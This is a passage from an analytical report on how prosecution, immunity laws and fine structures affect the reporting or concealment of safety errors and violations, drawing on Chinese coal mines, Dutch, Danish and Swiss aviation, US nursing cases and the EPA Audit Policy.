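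### Hidden accidents in coal mines

Mine owners went beyond relabelling and concealed accidents or deaths. Yang and colleagues searched official investigation reports, court judgments and a news archive for coal-mine accidents that somebody had tried to hide but that later came to light. They found 180, which had killed 1,053 people. The perpetrators hid the whole accident in 153 cases (85 percent) and understated the deaths in the other 27.

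The understated cases show how bunching happens. Chinese rules classify accidents by death toll, with thresholds at 3, 10 and 30, and a higher class brings investigators from a higher level of government and heavier penalties. In 25 of the 27 cases, the false toll put the accident exactly one class lower. After an explosion killed 36 workers at the Babao mine in 2013, the first report gave 29 deaths. When ten people died at a mine in Hunan province in 2017, the report gave nine.

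To hide a death completely, a mine owner has to buy the family's silence. After three miners died at another Hunan mine in 2013, the owner offered each family 1.3 million yuan ($162,500). They received 1 million immediately, with 200,000 due after a month of silence and the last 100,000 after five months. The families declared that the men had died of a stomach illness. The national standard for compensation was then about 620,000 yuan, so the owner offered nearly 700,000 yuan extra per man. He presumably expected a report to cost him more than that. Investigators often cited the cost of halting production as a reason for cover-ups, and the managers of Etienne's French chemical plant feared the same thing. When an owner hides an accident, the state's rescue teams don't come, so concealment can also cause deaths.

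China already had a penalty for concealment. Since 2006, anyone who fails to report a safety accident or falsifies the report has faced up to three years in prison, and up to seven in extreme cases. In the 80 cases with an official investigation report, the authorities fined the company in 84 percent, fined individuals in 74 percent, referred people to the courts in 61 percent, and closed or suspended the mine in 11 percent. Yang and colleagues call this lenient. The rate of court referrals is not obviously lenient, but the authorities seldom closed or suspended mines, which is the penalty owners seem to have feared most.

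The sample contains only cover-ups that failed, so nobody can use it to calculate the probability of detection or tell whether the harsher penalties led to more or less hiding. It has more cases after 2010, but court records only became available from 2013, so better sources may explain the increase.

Much of the fall in China's official coal mining death rate is probably real, even though the official figures are too low. The rate fell from 3.85 deaths per million tonnes of coal in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019. If mines had become no safer, they would have had to hide about 98 percent of deaths in 2019, and more if they were already hiding some in 2001. Over the same period, China tightened rules, closed small and dangerous mines, and changed penalties, so the fall cannot be credited to punishment alone.

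Korea's parliament voted on 1 October 2026 to allow fines of up to 5 percent of operating profit for companies whose safety violations kill three or more workers within a year, according to Kim Min-ji (2026), in *'영업익 5% 과징금' 산안법 본회의 통과⋯반복 산재엔 '등록 말소'*. Researchers will be able to check whether companies start to cluster at two deaths, just below the threshold. A company with a third death has good reason to argue that its own violation did not cause it. The check may take years because very few companies reach three deaths in a year, as one lawmaker who supported the fines pointed out.

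### When a high count is a good sign

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams work, compared eight nursing units in two American hospitals. Researchers counted each unit's medication errors by reviewing patients' records and asking the staff, while Edmondson surveyed the nurses about their managers and teamwork. She expected the better-led units to make fewer errors, but they had more on record.

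She suspected that nurses in those units were more willing to talk about mistakes. To check, she sent in a research assistant, who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results, to interview staff and watch them work. He ranked the units by how openly people discussed errors, and his ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors. In some of the units with low counts, nurses said that managers blamed people for mistakes.

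A safer unit can have a higher error count than a less safe one if it records a larger share of its errors. Suppose a well-led unit makes 20 errors a month and records 80 percent of them, while a badly led unit makes 40 and records 25 percent. The first unit records 16 errors and the second records 10, so the safer unit's count is 60 percent higher.

Edmondson had only eight units and no independent count of the errors that actually happened, so she could not prove that the well-led units were safer. The hospitals also had not assigned managers to units at random, so good managers might have ended up in units with sicker patients and more drugs to give. Still, the blind interviews make openness the more convincing explanation. The sanction in her study was a manager's disapproval, which is much milder than prosecution, and she did not vary it. Her findings apply to a nurse's initial decision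 about whether to tell anyone. At that stage, a small but fairly certain penalty seems to be enough to keep people quiet, much as higher premiums were enough for Korean employers.

Regulators therefore need to compare incident counts with outcomes that are harder to hide, such as deaths and serious injuries. If reports of harmless events rise while deaths and serious injuries hold steady or fall, people are probably reporting a larger share of incidents. They are probably hiding more if minor reports fall sharply while serious harm stays the same. A hospital director who rewards the units with the fewest recorded errors could easily be rewarding those whose nurses are afraid to report them.

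## What happened when professionals were prosecuted or protected

The nurses Edmondson studied feared a manager's disapproval. Some professionals have seen a colleague prosecuted for a mistake, while others work under laws that protect them from prosecution if they report their own mistakes. Campaigners for legal protection often cite figures from the Netherlands and Denmark on reporting before and after a prosecution or a protective law. In a newer case, a US jury convicted a nurse in 2022 over a fatal error that she had reported herself.

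### The Schiphol controllers

On 10 December 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was accelerating for take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway ahead and abandoned the take-off. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022), an entry in an online aviation-safety encyclopedia, describes how several people and a badly arranged control tower contributed to the incident.

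The controllers could not see the tow because of the weather. An assistant controller had no ground-radar screen, so she had to work out the tow's position from an unclear radio exchange with the driver. A trainee controller with a screen saw the tow at the edge of the runway, concluded that it had finished crossing, and cleared the Delta jet for takeoff. His coach was busy supervising the rest of the tower. LVNL, which provides Dutch air traffic control, investigated and made 23 recommendations, all on matters such as equipment, staffing and handovers.

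About two years later, prosecutors charged all three controllers with providing air traffic control in a dangerous manner. According to LVNL's account in the *Safety Evolution Guide* from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic providers, the trial court fined two of them and acquitted the third, and the appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no sentence. The fines were about $450 each, according to SKYbrary, and the appeal court treated the case as a minor infringement, for which Dutch law presumes blame without requiring the prosecutor to prove it.

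EUROCONTROL said the prosecution had halved the number of incident reports from controllers, and LVNL's head told Moxon that "we are still suffering because of it". People have repeated the 50 percent figure ever since. LVNL's own yearly counts, in the CANSO guide, cover reported incidents that air traffic control had caused:

| Year | Reported incidents caused by air traffic control | The court case |
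|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45 | Prosecutors bring charges around the end of the year |
| 2001 | 36 | Trial court fines two controllers and acquits one |
| 2002 | 26 | Appeal court finds all three guilty |
| 2003 | 27 | – |
| 2004 | 45 | – |

The largest fall in this table is 42 percent, from 45 to 26. With numbers this small, five yearly counts would vary at least this much by chance about one time in twenty, even if controllers' underlying reporting rate were constant. The table also has no figures from before 2000, so it doesn't show whether that year was unusually high.

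LVNL (2024), in a later submission on good practice, wrote that reports "tumbled" after the 2002 convictions. But the decline seems to have started earlier, since LVNL's counts had already fallen by a fifth in 2001 and hardly changed between 2002 and 2003. *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009), a master's thesis that Dekker supervised, also dates the dip to 2001, in reports of both severe and less severe incidents. If the case discouraged controllers from reporting, the charges and the first trial probably mattered more than the final verdict.

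Reports had returned to 45 by 2004, two years before legal protection arrived in 2006. Controllers may have become less afraid once the case was over, or LVNL's public campaign for protection may have reassured them. More incidents may also have happened that year. The prosecution may still have reduced reporting between 2001 and 2003, but the figures do not support the claim that only legal immunity brings reports back.

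LVNL was lobbying for a change in the law and had a reason to stress the damage, but it also published the recovery, which weakens its argument. It says that after the case, controllers reported only "comfortable" incidents and cooperated less with investigations. If so, the reports became less useful as well as fewer.

### What Dutch pilots and controllers said

Houtman had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before he joined LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation. He conducted 57 interviews and collected 35 questionnaires from pilots, controllers, police, lawyers, judges and others. He found most interviewees through personal contacts. Pilots and controllers who had been through a judicial investigation said colleagues reported less afterwards. The reason interviewees gave most often for not reporting was fear of repercussions, especially of a judicial investigation.

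However, professionals seldom named fear of punishment first when explaining why they did not report incidents. Many said they never heard what happened to earlier reports or saw no improvement afterward. Others mentioned shame, paperwork or the belief that an incident was too minor to matter. The aviation prosecutor doubted that prosecutions reduced reporting and said the industry had never given him data showing that they did.

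Houtman's interviews support the claim that many people in Dutch aviation felt threatened and thought judicial investigations lead to fewer reports. He concluded that he had proved investigations have this effect, but the interviews don't establish that. He also asked two Dutch airlines that had been through judicial investigations after accidents, one of which led to pilots' convictions. Both said they saw no fall in reports after the accident, the start of the prosecution or the sentencing. One was running a campaign to encourage reporting at the time and acknowledged that this could have hidden an effect.

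He suggested, but did not test, that controllers might react more strongly because they meet many colleagues during a shift, which spreads news and anxiety, while a pilot works with one colleague in a cockpit. Another possible explanation is that LVNL was a single organisation whose staff were prosecuted over an incident without a crash, whereas the airline cases followed accidents, which pilots may have seen as exceptional.

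Prosecution was also rare. According to Houtman's figures, the police investigated 100 to 150 aviation events a year and passed about 11 to the prosecutor. About 10 of those ended with a payment, and fewer than one a year went to court. Controllers who stopped reporting because of the Schiphol case were therefore reacting to a small chance of a small fine. Several interviewees said people feared the investigation itself, which could last for years and had an unpredictable outcome. If the interviewees are right, reducing the maximum penalty would do little to reassure anyone if prosecutors could still investigate every report.

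### The protection that followed

LVNL, the airline KLM and several professional associations spent years asking prosecutors, police and members of parliament to change the rules. According to CANSO's guide, some of those they approached said that anyone unwilling to risk prosecution should find another job. The talks made more progress after LVNL went to the press. The resulting rules have, since 2006, protected people who report incidents, and LVNL says it began using them in January 2007.

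The European Union later used the Dutch arrangement as an example for Regulation 376/2014, according to LVNL. The Regulation has applied since November 2015. It replaced the 2003 directive and extended protection to voluntary reports. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2020) set out the main terms in an instruction to prosecutors:

- Certain professionals have to report occurrences that pose a significant risk to aviation safety, and anyone else may report voluntarily.
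- Governments may not bring civil or administrative proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent infringements that they know about only because somebody reported them.
- The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also excludes a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

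The Dutch instruction applies the same limits to criminal prosecution. The aviation authorities read the reports first and forward only those that suggest intent or gross negligence. Prosecutors can use a forwarded report as a lead or as evidence against other people, but not as evidence against the person who wrote it, because the European Court of Human Rights does not let a court convict people using statements the law forced them to make. A controller who reports an incident therefore has little reason to worry about herself, but still has reason to worry about her colleagues.

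Because of the word "only", the special protection no longer applies if the prosecutor also learns of the incident from an inspection or an anonymous tip. The prosecutor then follows the general policy, which normally reserves prosecution for gross negligence but allows settlements for lesser offences. In practice, only recreational and small commercial operators face these settlements. Protection is thus strongest when only the reporter knows what happened, which is when a regulator would otherwise be least likely to find out.

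By 2024, according to LVNL, prosecutors had brought no case in commercial aviation for more than ten years. LVNL now analyses about 2,000 incident reports a year and draws 10 to 15 recommendations from them. This figure isn't comparable with the 45 reports in 2004, because the earlier counts covered only incidents that air traffic control had caused. LVNL also introduced electronic reporting in 2010, and staff can now file a report without naming the people involved.

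### Switzerland without the protection

Swiss prosecutors have more freedom. Negligently endangering public traffic, in the air or on the road, can bring up to three years in prison. *Just Culture in Switzerland* (Hummel and Baumgartner, 2023) describes the cases of three air traffic controllers, including Hummel's own.

On 15 March 2011, two aircraft began taking off at the same time on crossing runways at Zurich. One pilot noticed and stopped. According to the aviation magazine Flying, the air traffic controller, Hummel, reported the incident, but journalists were calling the head of the air traffic company before the internal report was filed. The prosecutor used the published safety investigation to bring charges. A district court acquitted Hummel in 2016, a higher court convicted him in 2018, and the Federal Court overturned the conviction in 2019. He began retraining in the tower in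 2021.

*Flying* also reported that a controller was convicted over a 2012 incident at Zurich, but an appeal court acquitted him in 2021. In a case from 2013, the Federal Court upheld a conviction but reduced the fine. Controllers' and pilots' unions protested against all three convictions at the time, and only the one from the 2013 case still stands.

The Swiss aviation industry formed a group to campaign for a law like the Dutch one. In December 2022 the government favoured separate rules for each sector over a general law that would also cover hospitals, railways and nuclear plants. LVNL reported in 2024 that Swiss members of parliament had since taken up the issue, and that Belgium had already changed its law.

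Hummel and Baumgartner give no figures for how many incidents Swiss controllers reported during these years, so the cases cannot show whether reporting fell. The cases do show that an organisation can still learn from an incident despite a prosecution. Zurich airport and its air traffic provider made 21 changes after the 2011 incident, including an extra controller at busy times and better alerts when two aircraft conflict. That incident was too public to hide, so the investigators already had enough information to recommend improvements.

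### Denmark's halved reports and new law

Aviation incident reporting in Denmark fell without any prosecution. In *Learning from Incidents*, Christensen (2007), a director of the Danish aviation authority, explains that a freedom-of-information request in 1997 forced the authority to release the contents of its incident reports. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped sending the authority additional information. By 1998, the number of reports was half the 1996 figure.

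The authority began talks with the transport ministry that year, and in 2001 parliament voted unanimously to change the law. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes how it works. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report certain events and can be fined for failing to. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence, or alcohol or drugs. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offence, and the public cannot obtain the reports under freedom-of-information law.

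Reports then averaged about 3,700 a year. Christensen gives a total of 20,722 by March 2007, with monthly figures ranging from 205 in December 2001 to 444 in September 2003. He doesn't give the number of reports in 1996 or 1998, so his figures can't be used to calculate how much the law raised reporting. The law also widened the range of people who had to report, which would have increased the number of reports even if people were no more willing to report than before.

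The law changed almost every term in the earlier reporting condition, r + L ≤ p × (F + S + L). Immunity cut r, the penalty for reporting, to zero. Confidentiality reduced L, the harm from lawsuits and bad publicity. The fine for not reporting added S, a concealment penalty. The detection probability p also rose, because pilots now have to report events that controllers caused, and vice versa. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is safe only if he has reported it too. As with the students in Landeo and Spier's experiment, each person has a reason to report rather than rely on the other's silence.

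The events of 1997 and 1998 suggest that the law's confidentiality provision increased reporting. Reports fell by half when the authority released their contents, and penalties did not become harsher at the same time. However, the release may also have made people more afraid of punishment, since an employer or prosecutor could now read what they had admitted. According to SKYbrary, controllers in 2000 were failing to report aircraft that had come too close together because they feared sanctions. The later rise in reports is weak evidence about the separate effects of immunity, the fine and confidentiality, because all three began together.

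A report can have consequences even when the person who filed it is immune from punishment. If a report shows that a controller has lost the skills the job requires, investigators can tell managers who filed it, and the employer can then retrain the controller or remove them from duty. Controllers who fear for their jobs may find this almost as worrying as a fine.

One Danish series is easier to interpret. In 2002, private pilots were involved in 23 reported runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. The authority ran a safety campaign that autumn, and the number rose to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 in the following years. Greater awareness probably explains at least part of the 2003 rise. Christensen attributes the later decline to improved safety, which is reasonable because the penalties for reporting and not reporting stayed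 the same throughout. But pilots may also have reported less as they forgot the campaign.

### American reporting programmes

The oldest large system of this sort is American. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board, and according to Christensen the crash led to the first US reporting system. Since 1975, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot fine them. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported in time and met certain other conditions, but the waiver does not cover crimes.

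Houtman put the number of reports at more than 30,000 a year in 2009. It is hard to say how much of that is due to the waiver, because the system has offered legal protection for most of its existence, so there is no long period without it to compare. The number does show that a regulator can offer leniency to people who report for decades and still receive many reports.

Better detection also seems to have raised reporting. Houtman quotes 1987 research by Tamuz on pilots' reports after computers began to record air traffic violations. Pilots filed far more reports about violations the computers could detect, as the reporting condition predicts when p rises and reporting has little downside. They also filed substantially more about dangerous situations the computers could not detect, perhaps because reporting had become a habit or because they were no longer sure what the computers could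 record.

Controllers have had their own reporting programme with the FAA since 2010. Their union told Flying that they had filed more than 165,000 reports, about 17,000 a year, and that some of the hazards would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The union helps run the programme and cited it to criticise the Swiss convictions. It did not say how many incidents controllers reported before 2010, so its figures cannot be used to work out how many reports immunity added.

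Several airlines could provide a better test. In the late 2000s, American and Delta were among the US carriers that let their pilots' reporting programmes lapse after disputes with unions over discipline. A closed programme receives no reports however willing pilots are to report, so a researcher would have to check whether pilots at those airlines sent more or fewer reports to NASA instead. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

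### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, could not find a prescribed sedative in a medication cabinet. She overrode the cabinet's controls and gave a 75-year-old patient a paralysing drug instead, and the patient died. Vaught reported the mistake immediately, and the hospital dismissed her. According to Fortune (2022), an anonymous tip about a year later led to an investigation and criminal charges. Prosecutors accused her of ten errors, including missing a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent.

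In March 2022 a jury convicted RaDonda Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What’s changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught’s conviction?* She had also lost her nursing licence.

Many nurses concluded that reporting a mistake could get them prosecuted. The prosecuted nurse's own report did not start the criminal case, though, so a rule against using reports as evidence would not have prevented it. Even under the Dutch rules, a prosecutor could still have acted on the tip if there was evidence of gross negligence.

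Nursing organisations predicted that the RaDonda Vaught verdict would discourage reporting. The critical-care nurses' association, AACN (2022), expected it to harm "timely and honest reporting". Linda Aiken, a nursing professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Hospitalist that everybody agreed it would have a "dampening effect" (*Why nurses are raging and quitting after the RaDonda Vaught verdict*).

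For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024), Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one academic hospital between May and July 2022. All eight thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses reported errors. Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. Several had become more defensive and now refused to act on a doctor's spoken order until it was in the patient's chart, even if that delayed care.

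Eight nurses from one hospital cannot show how American nurses reacted. The interviewers asked about attitudes and did not count reports, and we don't know how the same nurses would have answered in 2021. Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, points out that nurses already feared personal blame for failures in the system before the verdict, so a prosecution would add to a fear that managers had already created. Dekeseredy and colleagues cite a survey in Washington State, conducted after a nurse there died by suicide in 2011 following a fatal dosing error. Half of the nurses surveyed thought an error would be held against them, and nearly a third hesitated to report. A review of 42 studies, summarised in AONL's *Nurses fearing retaliation don’t report medication errors, near misses*, found that the reaction nurses expected from superiors, colleagues and patients mattered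 most.

### Reports after the verdict

Pennsylvania is the best place to look for a change in reporting, because it is the only state that requires hospitals to report every event that harmed or could have harmed a patient. Reports there fell by 11.1 percent in the year of the verdict, from 288,882 in 2021 (Kepner and Jones, 2022, *Patient safety trends in 2021*) to 256,679 in 2022 (Kepner and Jones, 2023, *Patient Safety Trends in 2022*). Reports of serious events rose by 7.7 percent, so reports of less serious events must have fallen by about 12 percent. Nurses hiding small mistakes would produce this pattern.

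Other details make that explanation less likely. Three facilities accounted for 57.8 percent of the fall. Without their 18,601 missing reports, the drop would have been about 5 percent of the 2021 total. Kepner calculated that the hospital reporting rate fell for the third year in a row in 2022, to 27.9 reports per 1,000 patient days, so the decline had begun before the verdict. The rate was also slightly higher in the second half of 2022 than in the first, even though the first half included the months before the jury convicted Vaught at the end of March. Nurses could have reacted earlier, when prosecutors charged her in 2019, but the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted hospitals during the same years.

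Reporting then recovered. The later totals come from *Patient Safety Trends in 2023* (Kepner and Jones, 2024) and *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026), and the 2024 rate comes from *2024 Pennsylvania Patient Safety Reporting* (Kepner, 2025).

| Year | Reports from all facilities | Hospital reports per 1,000 patient days |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 288,882 | 29.5 |
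| 2022 | 256,679 | 27.9 |
| 2023 | 287,997 | – |
| 2024 | about 315,000 | 32.4 |
| 2025 | 326,672 | 32.0 (preliminary) |

If the verdict reduced reporting in Pennsylvania, the effect was small and brief enough for other changes to hide it. The table also cannot show that nurses became more honest after 2022. Kepner and Jones warn that yearly changes may come from differences in how facilities report. The law also puts the duty to report on the facility, so a nurse's silence would matter most for errors that nobody else saw.

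National figures did not fall either. The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals, and its *Sentinel Event Data 2023 Annual Review* (2024) counts events that caused death or other serious harm. Hospitals voluntarily reported 1,067 in 2021, 1,296 in 2022 and 1,358 in 2023. This is weak evidence about nurses, because the hospital makes the report and many people usually know when a patient has died or been seriously injured. The commission itself says in its *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) that nobody should draw conclusions about trends from voluntary reports.

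### Kentucky's immunity law

Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that Kentucky had become the first state to protect health workers from prosecution for medical errors, and linked the law to the Vaught case. Both chambers passed House Bill 159 unanimously, and the governor signed it in March 2024. According to the lawyers Byrd and Virgin (2024), it grants immunity from criminal liability for harm arising from health services, except in cases of gross negligence or wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct. The law does not prevent patients from suing.

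The law might not have protected Vaught. The prosecutor, who alleged that she made ten errors and ignored a warning label, would probably have called her conduct grossly negligent, and a jury would have had to decide whether it was. The law also does not stop employers and licensing boards from acting, and Vaught lost her job and her licence before she was convicted.

Kentucky nurses get immunity whether they report a mistake or hide it, whereas Danish controllers must report within 72 hours to get it. Kentucky's law therefore removes one reason to hide mistakes but doesn't add a reason to report them. It should still increase reporting if nurses stay silent mainly because they fear prosecution. If they are more worried about managers, as the review of 42 studies suggests, reporting may hardly change.

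### How much the cases prove about cause

Reporting fell in the Netherlands and Denmark soon after an event in each country that gave people reason to be afraid, and people in each country's industry blamed that event at the time. It is therefore more likely than not that fear caused part of each fall. The size of that part is unknown because neither country has published a count of the incidents that actually happened.

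People who favour legal protection also choose which cases to cite. LVNL says its own case is still one of the only reported examples of prosecutions harming safety reporting at an air traffic provider. Advocates rarely mention the two Dutch airlines that saw no fall in reports, and an organisation whose reports held steady after a trial has little reason to publish that. The well-known cases therefore make falls in reporting look more typical than they are.

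These cases also don't compare severe punishments with mild ones. The Dutch court imposed small fines and then no sentence, Denmark's fall in reports followed the release of documents, and Vaught avoided prison. If fear did reduce reports at LVNL, a modest penalty was enough, but the case doesn't show whether a prison sentence would have reduced them further. South Korea threatened executives with prison and saw no collapse in recorded injuries, but those executives were not usually the ones who had to admit an error.

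Air traffic control providers could measure the effect directly by comparing radar records with controllers' reports for several years before and after a trial. Radar records show when two aircraft came too close, whether or not the controller reported it, so a provider could calculate the disclosure rate. In hospitals, researchers could review patient records from before and after March 2022 and check how many of the errors in them nurses had reported. HHS OIG has already done this kind of record review for patients who left hospital in 2018.

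## What leads companies to disclose their own violations

Companies, unlike air traffic controllers, can save money by breaking a safety rule. A government that wants them to come forward therefore has to decide how much of the penalty to waive. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made that choice in its 1995 Audit Policy. Researchers have studied this policy more closely than any other corporate self-reporting scheme, and they disagree about why companies use it.

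### What the Audit Policy offers

A US environmental fine generally has two parts. The gravity component punishes the violation according to its severity, and the economic benefit component takes back what the company saved by breaking the rule. A company that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity component, according to EPA, though the agency can still collect the economic benefit. The conditions are:

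- The company found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system.
- It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring, sampling or auditing that the law requires.
- It told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery.
- It did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation or heard of it from someone else.
- It corrected the violation and repaired any damage, usually within 60 days.
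- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
- It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the past five.
- The violation caused no serious harm, could not have presented an imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement.
- The company cooperated.

A company that meets every condition except the first still gets 75 percent off the gravity component. If it discloses a possible crime and meets the conditions, EPA does not recommend prosecution.

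A company that discloses a violation still owes the economic benefit it gained, so that nobody profits from breaking a rule and then confessing. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, gives the example of a plant that neglects to sample a waste stream for several months. If the plant discloses this, it owes only what it saved on sampling. Most companies paid nothing. EPA had penalty data on 70 percent of disclosures from 2001 to 2005, and it waived the penalty completely in 97 percent of those.

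A company must discover the violation voluntarily, but it can earn the discount even if another law already requires it to disclose the violation, as EPA (2021) explains in its answers to common questions. The 21-day disclosure period starts when any officer, employee or agent has reasonable grounds to think a violation may have occurred. An engineer's message in a chat channel, like the one at Cruise, could therefore start the period before any lawyer knew about the problem.

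Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, a small share of the facilities EPA regulates. In 2005, by Stafford's count, about 1.1 million facilities were subject to EPA's rules, EPA inspected or evaluated 21,000, and about 1,500 disclosed a violation.

### Do inspections push companies to disclose?

If fear of detection leads companies to report violations, they should disclose more where inspectors visit more often. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, summarise their companion study, which found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them, had taken enforcement action against them, or had targeted them in a "compliance incentive program". In these programmes, EPA writes to companies, invites them to audit themselves, and warns them that inspections will follow. In its letter to small steel mills,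 EPA urged them to act "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections of minimills".

Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, found no such effect. He compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 chosen at random from those that had not used the policy but that regulators had caught breaking an environmental law in the same period. Neither inspections nor enforcement actions were associated with the odds of disclosing. He concluded that regulators can do relatively little to increase self-policing.

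The comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. Companies that get caught have usually attracted regulators' attention, often through an inspection. The best comparison would be with companies that broke a rule, kept quiet and were never caught, but no researcher has a list of them. Suppose inspectors had recently visited 30 percent of the companies that disclosed and 10 percent of the undetected ones. The odds of a recent inspection would then be almost four times as high among disclosers. But if inspectors had also visited 30 percent of the companies they caught, comparing disclosers with those companies would show no difference.

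This cannot be the whole explanation, because an earlier study by Stretesky and Gabriel also used violators that regulators had caught and did find an effect. According to Toffel and Short, that study covered violations of the Clean Air Act and found more disclosure in industries and regions with many inspections. The choice of measure may matter, because a company's own inspection record is closely tied to whether regulators caught it, while the inspection rate in its region is not. The unit of comparison matters too. If a company with 40 plants discloses a violation at the one plant that inspectors visited, a comparison of whole companies can easily miss this.

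Most of the evidence suggests that inspections and enforcement actions lead companies to disclose more violations. Toffel and Short also cite two studies in which recently inspected firms were more likely to obey rules that required them to report their own pollution. These results support the view that companies disclose violations because they fear being caught. They don't show whether larger fines would lead to more disclosures, since the studies looked at inspections and enforcement actions and did not vary the size of the fine. Taken at face value, Stretesky's result doesn't support the view that enforcement frightens companies into hiding violations, because he did not find fewer disclosures among companies that faced more enforcement.

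He also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones. Large companies are more likely to have compliance staff who run audits and know about the discount, so a waiver may do little for a small firm that has never looked for violations.

### Mostly paperwork

EPA has often cited the number of disclosures as proof that the policy works. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations companies disclosed with those EPA found through its usual enforcement. They coded the files of 137 disclosure cases from 1994 to 1999, which contained about 3,400 violations.

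| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Found by EPA's usual enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| All other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average proposed fine per violation | $5,674 | $17,800 in administrative cases, $527,236 in civil court cases |

The fines are the amounts EPA proposed before any discount. Companies disclosed roughly 290 non-paperwork violations in six years, while EPA found nearly 14,000 in the cases where it recorded the type.

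The telephone company GTE made one of the largest disclosures. It reported 600 violations at 314 sites, and 511 of them were failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. EPA then reached agreements with ten other telecommunications companies over 1,300 violations at more than 400 sites, again mostly reporting failures. Those companies had probably realised that EPA now knew what to look for.

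Paperwork can matter, because local authorities need to know which chemicals a building holds before they deal with a spill or a fire. But the disclosed violations were mild even for their type. Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared fines within the same section of the same law, and the average fine for disclosed violations was lower in six of the eight sections where they could do so.

The data are old, and Stafford writes that disclosures later increased and the mix of laws shifted, but EPA's database did not contain enough detail to repeat the analysis. Stretesky's sample, which runs a year later, was also skewed towards violations of reporting rules. EPA has since made such violations easier to disclose. Its online portal automatically closes qualifying violations of the chemical-reporting law with no civil penalty, according to the National Law Review, so recent disclosures may include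 just as many paperwork violations as the early ones.

### Why serious violations stay hidden

Pfaff and Sanchirico's most convincing explanation lies in the structure of the fine. Let x be the share of the total fine F that punishes gravity, and p the detection probability. A company that discloses pays only the economic benefit, F × (1 − x). By the earlier reporting condition, that is cheaper than hiding when

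x > 1 − p

The total fine cancels out, so doubling both parts of it changes nothing.

GTE's gravity component was $2.38 million, but its economic benefit was only $52,264 because telling the authorities about a battery costs very little. Gravity made up 98 percent of the total, so disclosure was cheaper as long as EPA had more than about a 2 percent chance of finding out. By contrast, a factory that saved $600,000 by not fitting a filter and faced a $400,000 gravity component would pay only the $600,000 if it disclosed. If it hid the violation and had a 20 percent chance of being caught, it would expect to pay $200,000. Disclosure would be cheaper only if the chance of detection were above 60 percent.

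If EPA also waived the economic benefit, a factory could run without the filter for years, confess, and keep the savings. But for companies that have just bought a facility, EPA can waive the economic benefit from before the purchase, and it accepts disclosures of more serious violations. A new owner did not choose the violation, so the waiver does not reward anyone for committing it.

The policy's conditions also exclude many emissions violations, which Pfaff and Sanchirico do not discuss. Factories that discharge into rivers need a permit that requires them to monitor their discharges. EPA says violations found through this monitoring are generally ineligible for the discount because the company did not discover them voluntarily. Similar rules apply to large sources of air pollution. These rules partly explain why unauthorised discharges into water were among the most common violations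 in EPA's own cases but almost absent from the disclosures. Companies may have reported many of these discharges under their permits without getting a discount.

The risk of private lawsuits probably also affects whether companies disclose. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that private parties generally cannot sue over a paperwork violation that a company has corrected and disclosed, while disclosed emissions are more likely to support a suit. EPA cannot waive these private claims.

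Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test their earlier suspicion that some companies disclose minor violations to keep inspectors away from major ones. Stafford's 2008 paper shows how a company could benefit from doing so. In her model, regulators inspect companies with poor records more often, and disclosing an accidental violation can move a company into the group inspected less often. Under some conditions, this leads the company to break other rules deliberately because it expects fewer inspections, while under others it discloses more and also complies better. The model cannot show which outcome is more common.

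The offer is even worse for serious incidents. EPA refuses the discount for violations that caused serious actual harm, and for those that "may have presented" an imminent and substantial danger even if nobody was hurt. The second exclusion could cover the most instructive near misses. EPA refused the discount on these grounds fewer than a dozen times between 1995 and 2020, including one case in which a community was evacuated and another in which an employee died. Either EPA reads the exclusions narrowly, or companies with serious incidents rarely apply because they know the rules. EPA says that many pollution releases do not meet the threshold, which supports the first explanation, but the shortage of emissions cases supports the second.

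The Audit Policy therefore offers only limited support for waivers. Its waivers bring out many disclosures, but mostly of violations that are cheap to fix and saved companies little money. The result doesn't support harsher punishment either, since a heavier fine would not change the factory's choice unless EPA found more violations or added a penalty for hiding them.

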